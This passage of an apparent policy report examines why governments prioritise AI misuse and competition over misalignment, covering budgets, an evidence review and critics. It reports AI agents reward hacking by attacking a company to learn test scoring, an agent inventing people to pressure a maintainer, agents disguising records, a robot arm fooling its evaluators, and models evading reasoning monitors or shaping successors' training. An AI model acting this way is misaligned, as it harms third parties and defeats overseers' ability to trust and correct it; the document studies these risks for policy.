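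By June 2026, Apollo Research could add to its original examples a bill in Illinois, a senator's letter to the executive, speeches on the Senate floor and a debate in the House of Lords. Most of these are statements rather than law, but they come from more legislatures and more people than the original examples.

### What the institutes have to spend

Money and staff are better evidence of a government's priorities than documents, because money and staff time used on one problem cannot be used on another. But spending and staffing figures are scarcer and harder to compare.

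The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the US testing center had a $10 million budget, about an eighth of the budget of the UK's AI Security Institute. This implies that the UK institute receives roughly $80 million a year. The US budget has barely changed since 2024, while the models the center tests have become far more capable.

The EU's effort is easier to measure by its staff. The New York Times counted about 40 people in the AI Office's safety unit in September 2026, little more than one for each company that received the office's first requests for information. The British institute has more than twice that number of technical specialists.

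None of these figures is broken down by risk. The British institute publishes a list of its research areas, but the list doesn't show how many people work in each. Even a budget by team wouldn't fully separate spending on misuse from spending on misalignment, since hacking tests serve work on both.

Research grants give clearer evidence. The UK's Alignment Project, which had over £27 million by February 2026, is a rare public programme devoted to misalignment alone, although companies and charities supplied part of the money. The US AI Action Plan of 2025 proposes similar research but gives no budget for it.

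### What governments spend on chips and computers

Spending on industry directly reflects governments' wish to win the AI competition, which document counts do not. The sums are also much larger.

- **United States:** The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in subsidies for chip factories, most of which the Commerce Department had awarded by January 2025. NIST, the agency that houses the AI testing center, originally ran the programme.
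- **European Union:** The European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI computing centres at the Paris summit in February 2025. It expects private investors to contribute.
- **United Kingdom:** The government's spending review of June 2025 promised up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh.
- **China:** The state set up the third phase of its national chip fund in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion.

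The Edinburgh supercomputer alone would cost about 28 times as much as the Alignment Project and more than ten times the AI Security Institute's annual budget. The gap is larger in the EU. If each of the AI Office's 40 safety staff cost €150,000 a year, the team would cost €6 million a year, and the EU's fund for computing centres is over 3,000 times that amount.

These comparisons exaggerate the difference in priority. Testing models well takes far less money than building factories and supercomputers. Subsidized chips also go into cars and telephones, and a public supercomputer can run safety experiments as well as train commercial models. Comparing each body's staff with the number its task requires is more useful. The EU has about a quarter of the minimum staff that Pour Demain recommends for 2030.

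The budgets of the AI institutes can't show how much governments spend on misuse compared with misalignment, either. Police forces, prosecutors' offices and national cyber agencies do most of the work against AI-assisted crime, and they count it as ordinary policing and security. When a detective spends a month on a fraud that used a cloned voice, no AI budget records it. Work on misalignment is rarely counted under other budgets in this way, so the published sums probably include a much larger share of it than of work against misuse.

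## Why do misuse and competition usually come first, and are the reasons good?

Officials seldom explain in writing why they put misuse and competition ahead of misalignment. Four reasons come up most often in their speeches and among their advisers: there is better evidence of misuse, agencies already exist to deal with it, a country that slows down alone may fall behind, and many safety measures help against both misuse and misalignment. Some critics think governments already pay too much attention to loss of control.

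### How good is the evidence?

Police and cyber agencies can point to people who used AI to commit fraud or break into networks, and to their victims. An official who spends money on fighting fraud this year can count cases next year. Until recently, the evidence on loss of control came almost entirely from experiments. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* urges policymakers to take the danger seriously but concedes that "hard evidence" of it "does not yet exist", though it does for malicious use.

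*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examined how good the experiments are. It used published accounts of how people might lose control of an AI system to identify eight properties that would contribute to that loss. It then assessed 19 studies of these properties, making 25 judgments because some studies covered several properties.

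Three of the researchers independently scored each study on three questions. Did it measure the property it claimed to measure, and not, for example, a model's memory of its training data? Did it cover the whole property? Would the result hold outside the experiment? They scored each question "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority decided. A single "insufficient" made the evidence speculative. Depending on the study's findings, mostly "proceed with caution" scores made the property weakly plausible or weakly implausible, and mostly "reasonable" scores made it highly plausible or highly implausible.

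Six of the eight properties came out as weakly plausible. The table sets these ratings beside what the break-ins of 2026 have added since.

| Property | Rating | What the 2026 incidents add |
|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting alone) | Weakly plausible | Hundreds of agents worked together for days |
| Copying itself | Speculative | Little |
| Pursuing a wrongly learned goal | Weakly plausible | Little |
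| Persuasion | Weakly plausible | An agent invented people to pressure a software maintainer, who refused |
| Reward hacking (gaming the measure of success) | Weakly plausible | Agents attacked a company to learn how a test was scored |
| Self-preservation | Weakly plausible | Little |
| Situational awareness | Weakly implausible | Models often mistook real targets for simulated ones |
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Some agents disguised records, but deception was rarely a motive |

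"Weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence and does not mean "unlikely". In one study of reward hacking, for example, researchers trained models on tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at. In less than 1 percent of cases, the models then rewrote the code that calculated their own rewards, without being taught to. Further training against cheating did not eliminate this. The result is worrying, but the researchers had designed the tasks to encourage cheating, so it is weak evidence of how often a model would do this in ordinary use. No study in the review scored "reasonable" on whether its result would hold outside the experiment.

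The ratings also depend on how strict the raters are. Most of the properties would become speculative under harsher scoring, while agency and strategic deception could become highly plausible under more generous scoring. Strategic deception stayed at least weakly plausible either way.

Uuk and colleagues covered models released up to mid-2025 and studies found up to that August, so the systems they describe are about a year older than those behind the best-known break-ins. They also favoured influential studies, which tend to report striking results. Three of the six authors work at the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. Both the choice of studies and the affiliation would likely push the ratings up, so bias against the risk probably doesn't explain the weak ratings.

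The incidents of 2026 changed the evidence most for reward hacking. The review had left open whether models would game their tests without researchers setting them up to do it, and OpenAI's agents did so and harmed a real company in the process. Theorists treat situational awareness as something a model needs to escape control, but Anthropic's models did harm partly because they lacked it. Yet *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the US security think tank CNAS, reports that on some misalignment tests Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated over 80 percent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor.

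The gap in evidence has narrowed, because officials can now point to cases outside experiments in which AI agents harmed strangers without anyone asking them to. But nobody has yet seen a system that people could not stop.

The Institute for Security and Technology proposes tracking the danger the way intelligence agencies track military threats, by agreeing in advance on what would count as a warning. It lists seven indicators, including scheming, self-preservation and unauthorized acquisition of resources, and proposes a scale from 0 to 5. At level 1, the signs appear only in research or controlled tests. At level 4, they are widespread in products, several appear together, or they come with concealment or measurable harm. The attack on Hugging Face fits this scale poorly. It began in a test, which suggests level 1, but it did measurable harm to another company and some agents tried to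 disguise what they had done, which suggests level 4. The institute seems to have assumed that danger would grow as systems moved from the laboratory into products.

Even before the incidents, the stronger evidence of fraud was a better reason to spend more on fraud than to do little about loss of control. Some of the missing evidence may never be safe to collect, because finding out whether a model can copy itself across the internet and survive attempts to remove it would require letting it try. Uuk and colleagues therefore recommend that governments respond to weak evidence by paying for better evidence, such as independent tests and incident reports. They also warn regulators not to take resources away from better-documented risks.

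Governments have not applied the standard of evidence consistently either. Biden's order and the ministers in Seoul gave prominence to biological weapons before anyone was known to have killed people with one developed with AI's help. According to Millar (2026), in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that "bad actors" had got around its safeguards to work on such weapons, among other things. Officials were right to act earlier, on the basis of a plausible account of what could go wrong. They also have a plausible account of how loss of control could happen.

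### The agencies that already exist

A minister worried about AI-assisted hacking can call a cyber agency the same day. Intelligence services track hostile groups, prosecutors charge criminals under laws older than AI, and export controls keep restricted chips from rival states. These tools work because people and governments fear prison, retaliation or economic loss. They cannot deter a misaligned model, and an export ban does nothing about a dangerous system that a company built and runs in its own country.

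Officials therefore tend to give a new problem to whoever can already handle part of it. Uuk and colleagues note that South Korea's institute covers loss of control while the US center focuses on weapons and cyberattacks, and they think the difference reflects an unstated judgment about priorities. New institutions need political agreement, which is scarce. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* says Washington appears to be years away from consensus on the security risks of advanced AI.

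This explains the ranking well but justifies it poorly. If no agency covers a danger, that may be a reason to create one. Governments also have more relevant experience than the argument implies, because they have long regulated machines that hurt people with no enemy involved. The Institute for Security and Technology compares loss of control to accidents in aviation, nuclear power and medicine, in which complex systems behaved in ways their operators could not correct in time.

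CNAS notes that in 1991 a timing error in the software of a Patriot missile battery kept it from intercepting an Iraqi Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. In 2003 Patriots shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. Failures like these led to decades of investment in testing. The testing methods only partly carry over to AI, because engineers cannot trace a neural network's behaviour in its code as they can with conventional software. An AI inspectorate would need new tests, but it could adopt many other existing practices, such as the duty to report near misses.

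Politicians may also expect to win few votes by talking about loss of control. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have not mobilized the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to picture. People become more concerned when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. This helps explain why loss of control gets little political attention, but not why competition gets so much, since none of those worries is about competing with China.

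### Falling behind, or losing together

The Pentagon stated in its January 2026 AI strategy, as quoted by CNAS, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". People can hold this view and still think misalignment is dangerous. If their country slows down alone, a rival may build the same dangerous system a few months later with fewer precautions. The world would then face the same danger, and the more careful country would have less say over the response.

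The reply is that no country gains by being first to build AI that nobody can control. A permanent loss of control would be as bad for China as for the United States, so each has a reason to hold back if the other does.

Both arguments can be right, depending on the numbers. Suppose a country would lose 1,000 points from a permanent loss of control. If it slows down alone, it loses 20 points of advantage. Because its rival carries on, the risk falls by only one percentage point, which is worth 10 points, so the country does better by racing. If both countries slow down, neither loses much ground, so each might lose 2 points, while the risk falls by five percentage points, which is worth 50. Both do better by slowing down, but each has to trust the other to do so.

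The argument for racing is strongest when the rival is close behind and no more careful, and when the precaution takes a lot of time. It is a weak reason to reject a quick measure such as reporting break-ins, and it is weak for a country with a long lead, which can use part of that lead for testing. The argument for holding back works only if both governments believe in the danger and can check on each other. In late 2026, Trump was still resisting shared limits, and the two countries' planned incident channel would not have let either inspect the other's laboratories.

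The idea of a shared loss also applies only to the worst cases, because a more limited loss of control would hurt some countries and spare others. A country that would suffer most of the damage from a system it deployed would have a selfish reason to be careful, even if its rivals were not. If most of the damage fell on foreigners instead, only rules or liability would give it that reason.

### Safety as a way to win

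CNAS and RAND, another US research organization, each take the race as given and argue that dealing with AI risk would help a country win it.

According to CNAS, the main limit on military AI used to be that models were not capable enough. As they improve, the limit becomes whether commanders can trust them. A planning system is more useful when it is connected to command networks, and a hacking system is more useful with access to the open internet, but granting that access to a system whose aims are in doubt would be reckless. The country with systems it can rely on would then have the military advantage.

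CNAS separates misalignment from ordinary unreliability. Making an unreliable targeting system more capable usually helps, but if the system has learned to aim at the wrong things, it may only get better at finding them. War may also expose faults that tests missed, because it produces situations nobody trained the system for. Armed forces want a system that will deceive an enemy but never their own officers, which is harder to train than simple honesty.

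The weakness of this argument is that a military will hold back only from systems it has reason to distrust. CNAS describes an experiment in which developers trained a robotic arm to grasp an object, using feedback from people watching through a camera. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping the object. A defence ministry that tested the arm the same way would have trusted it and bought it. Competition gives buyers a reason to remove the misalignment they can see, but hidden misalignment doesn't affect them until it causes harm.

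CNAS recognizes this problem and recommends exercises in which a team plays a model working against its operators, purchases from at least two independent developers, and public research on problems companies neglect. It also wants the US testing center to add alignment to its main subjects.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), written for RAND, makes the broader economic case that countries will still be competing over AI long after a very advanced system is built. Governments tend to treat building that system as the end of the race. Jackson thinks the winner will be the country that gains the most from AI over many years, after subtracting the losses from the accidents, crime and unrest that come with it.

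A small difference in damage can decide such a race. Suppose AI brings the leading country $100 billion a year in benefits and causes $90 billion in damage, for a net gain of $10 billion. A rival starts three years later and gets the same benefits but suffers 5 percent less damage, the margin Jackson uses, so its net gain is $14.5 billion a year. The rival's total gain passes the leader's in the leader's tenth year. If the leader's damage were $102 billion instead, the leader would lose $2 billion a year while the rival gained about $3 billion. Jackson warns that with still more damage, winning the sprint could amount to losing. Yet neither the US AI Action Plan nor China's recent plans treat managing AI risk in general as a source of national advantage.

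Jackson's conclusion requires a race that lasts long enough for the more careful country to catch up. If the first country to build a much more capable AI could use it to disable its rivals' defences, the more careful country might not get its ten years. Jackson also counts every kind of AI harm, including unemployment and misuse, and focuses more on how people deploy AI than on how companies train it. Good backups and quick repairs would help a country cope with many faulty agents but would do little about a system that nobody could switch off. The paper therefore makes a good case for preparing for limited losses of control, but it offers much less on permanent ones.

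### Do the same measures cover both risks?

The ranking matters mainly because some measures help with only misuse or only misalignment. Others help with both. Uuk and colleagues point out, for example, that tests of persuasion and self-copying are useful for both.

| Measure | Use against misuse | Use against misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Securing a model's files | Stops thieves | Stops a model from copying itself out, if the defences also guard against insiders |
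| Testing hacking ability | Shows what a criminal could do with the model | Shows what the model could do on its own |
| Incident reporting | Warns other possible victims | Reveals bad tendencies, if near misses count |
| Vetting customers | High | Low |
| Prosecuting offenders | High | Low |
| Testing for hidden aims | Low | High |
| Limiting a model's role in training its successors | Low | High |

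A government that puts misalignment last may fund the shared measures but never those in the last two rows. The final row matters because a misaligned model can do damage long before release. CNAS gives the example of a model that helps build its successor and produces training data that reinforces its own tendencies. Checking the successor just before release might be too late, especially if the first model also helped evaluate it.

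Some shared measures can backfire if officials have only one risk in mind. CNAS warns that if a government refuses to buy models whose written reasoning contains signs of bad intentions, developers may train their models not to show those signs. The new models would pass the check but could be just as misaligned. For such reasons, Uuk and colleagues want regulators to analyse misuse and loss of control separately, even where the same team works on both.

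### Does loss of control already get too much attention?

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, gives a strong version of the complaint. Cigarette companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies do something new by warning that their own products might one day destroy civilization. In this account, the warnings make discrimination and deepfakes look minor and make the companies look like the only people who can keep the technology in check. Kayser-Bril notes that in September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen repeated the industry's warning about extinction and, moments later, praised the voluntary rules AI companies had designed in the United States.

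Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction "a story imposed by the AI industry itself". AlgorithmWatch, the research and advocacy group that published Kayser-Bril's article, objects that funding alignment, including through the UK's Alignment Project, helps prioritise superintelligence over democratic governance, the environment and corporate accountability. Heidy Khlaaf's objection is narrower. The AI Now Institute reports that Khlaaf accepts that AI has real safety problems but separates them from "unsubstantiated extinction claims", and wants people to use established risk assessment methods.

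A milder view is that the danger is real but distant. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) welcomed the Paris summit's move away from existential risk because resources were limited and other harms were more urgent. It found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. Sixteen months later, METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic made that claim out of date. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), which calls the fear of extinction an ideological distraction, argued that nobody had observed sustained recursive self-improvement or misalignment that was both lethal and intractable. The claim about self-improvement has become harder to defend, but the one about misalignment still stands, since none of the known break-ins killed anyone.

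Whether or not the danger is real, the claim that warnings of existential risk are a distraction needs its own evidence. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the claim into two steps. The warnings must have certain effects, such as increasing investment in AI or giving technology executives more influence, and those effects must draw attention away from present harms. They find weak support for both steps. Investment in generative AI did rise nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and some of the new money could pay for work on present harms. Uuk, who also led the review of the evidence, works for the Future of Life Institute and so has a stake in the answer.

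*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) found that warnings about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophes but no less concerned about present harms. A blog post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, quotes Hoes as saying the sample size was 10,800. The study is good evidence about the public, but *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) rightly notes that it doesn't show what happens inside institutions, where one grant can displace another.

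The claim that AI safety is a corporate plot is even weaker. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without company ties. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Several company leaders also gave the same warnings before they had companies to protect. Still, companies can benefit from a sincere warning, so the leaders' sincerity doesn't settle whether the warnings have shifted policy.

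Governments' actions give the critics only limited support. The EU put rules on AI in hiring and credit scoring in the same law as its duties on frontier models, and competitiveness was a main reason it later delayed the hiring and credit rules. The UK fits the critics' argument best, because ministers removed bias from the AI Security Institute's remit and kept misalignment in it. But the ministers justified that change by citing crime, national security and growth. Where present harms have lost priority, competition and security seem to have displaced them far more than loss of control has.

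The two camps can also work together. The Future of Life Institute and the youth group Encode Justice published a joint letter on both present harms and emerging threats. An independent auditor with access to a company's models could look for discrimination as well as deception.

### Which disagreements are about facts?

More evidence could settle some of these disputes. Researchers can measure how often models misbehave outside tests, how fast AI is improving, how far one country is behind another, and whether an agency that starts working on loss of control does less about bias. People's answers to these questions shape the policies they want. For instance, FAS's *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) suggests that those who expect superintelligence soon may think regulation needs a revolutionary approach.

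Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Suppose two officials agree that a sum of money could either prevent 200 frauds next year or lower the chance of a national disaster by one in a million. One may prefer to prevent the frauds because their victims would certainly suffer, while the other may give extra weight to the disaster because nobody could undo the harm. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that even a 5 percent chance of the worst case should make loss of control a security priority. It does not offer 5 percent as an estimate, so its argument is about how much risk a society should accept. People also disagree about whether harm to foreigners counts as much as harm at home, and whether discrimination deserves priority because it often falls on those with the least power.

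Where to put the burden of proof is also a question of values, though people often argue about it as if it were a question of fact. Uuk and colleagues follow the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay action against irreversible harm. Someone who wants strong evidence before governments restrict a useful technology could read the same 19 studies, agree with every rating and still oppose new duties.

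The Pentagon's statement about speed and alignment mixes facts with values. Intelligence agencies can estimate how far ahead China is, and engineers can estimate how often a system will fail, but elected politicians should decide how many failures to accept for a lead. Brookings' advice to put other harms first also combined a value, concern for urgent problems, with a forecast of slow progress. That forecast has failed, so someone who shares the concern could reasonably count misalignment among the urgent problems.
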